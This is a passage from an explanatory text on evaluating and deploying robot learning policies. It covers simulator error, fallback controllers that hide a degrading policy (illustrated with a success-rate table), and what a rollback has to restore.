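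More simulated trials do not correct a simulator with the wrong physics. Ma and Wu showed this with a learned simulator that assumed an object moves in proportion to the push, although hard pushes moved it less. After a search through 256 candidate pushes, the simulated success rate for the chosen push was about 41 percentage points too high. Running new simulated trials for every candidate made no difference, because the new trials had the same error in their physics. When the real motion was proportional to the push, the simulator was off by less than half a percentage point.

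A simulated test is more useful for rejecting versions than for releasing them. It can still reject a good version if the simulator's errors make that version look worse than it is. Engineers can estimate how often the test is wrong by checking some of its results on the robot.

### Fallbacks that hide a worsening policy

After release, the robot usually still has an action gate, a recovery policy or a supervisor. These can keep the success rate high while the policy underneath gets worse. Suppose the policy succeeds alone in 80% of attempts, and a fallback rescues three quarters of the rest:

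| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds alone | 80% | 60% |
| Rescued by the fallback | 15% | 30% |
| Total success | 95% | 90% |
| Attempts that need the fallback | 20% | 40% |

Total success has fallen by five points, so a rollback rule with a 15% threshold does not fire. But the policy on its own now fails twice as often as before, and the robot depends on the fallback in twice as many attempts. If the fallback misses a hazard, there may be nothing else to prevent an accident.

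The simplest remedy is to record which controller or person was in command at every step and to count a rescued attempt as a policy failure. Turning the fallback off for the test would give a cleaner measurement, but on hardware it would remove the protection when it is most likely to be needed. Crediting rescues to the policy can also distort training, as with HIL-SERL. TORL-VLA, a method described by Luo and colleagues, gives the policy no credit for success after a takeover.

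### What a rollback restores

A rollback has to restore more than the policy's weights. Luo and colleagues point out that an old policy may not work with a newer world model, memory format or control program, so engineers should save and restore compatible versions together. Seemingly minor settings can matter too. For example, many policies output numbers on a standard scale, which other software converts into movements. If an update changes the conversion, an old limit of 0.1 may allow a larger movement.

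The rollback in the study by Qin and colleagues had a small fault of this kind. The learning software stored the best reward each skill had achieved so far. Restoring an old version did not reset that record, so the software could keep comparing new versions with one that the rollback had removed.

A software rollback cannot repair physical damage. A bent finger, for example, may make the old policy fail at grasps it used to manage, and its earlier test results then no longer apply. The hardware may also have caused the drop in performance that prompted the rollback, in which case restoring the old policy will not help. Running both versions again on the same day, in random order, can show whether the update or the hardware caused the drop. If both now do badly, the robot probably needs repair.

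A rollback also can't prevent damage that happens before the problem is detected. If it takes 30 attempts to detect a drop in performance, any of those 30 may cause damage. A new version therefore needs a limit on the number of attempts and a way to stop the robot immediately, both in place from the first physical trial.
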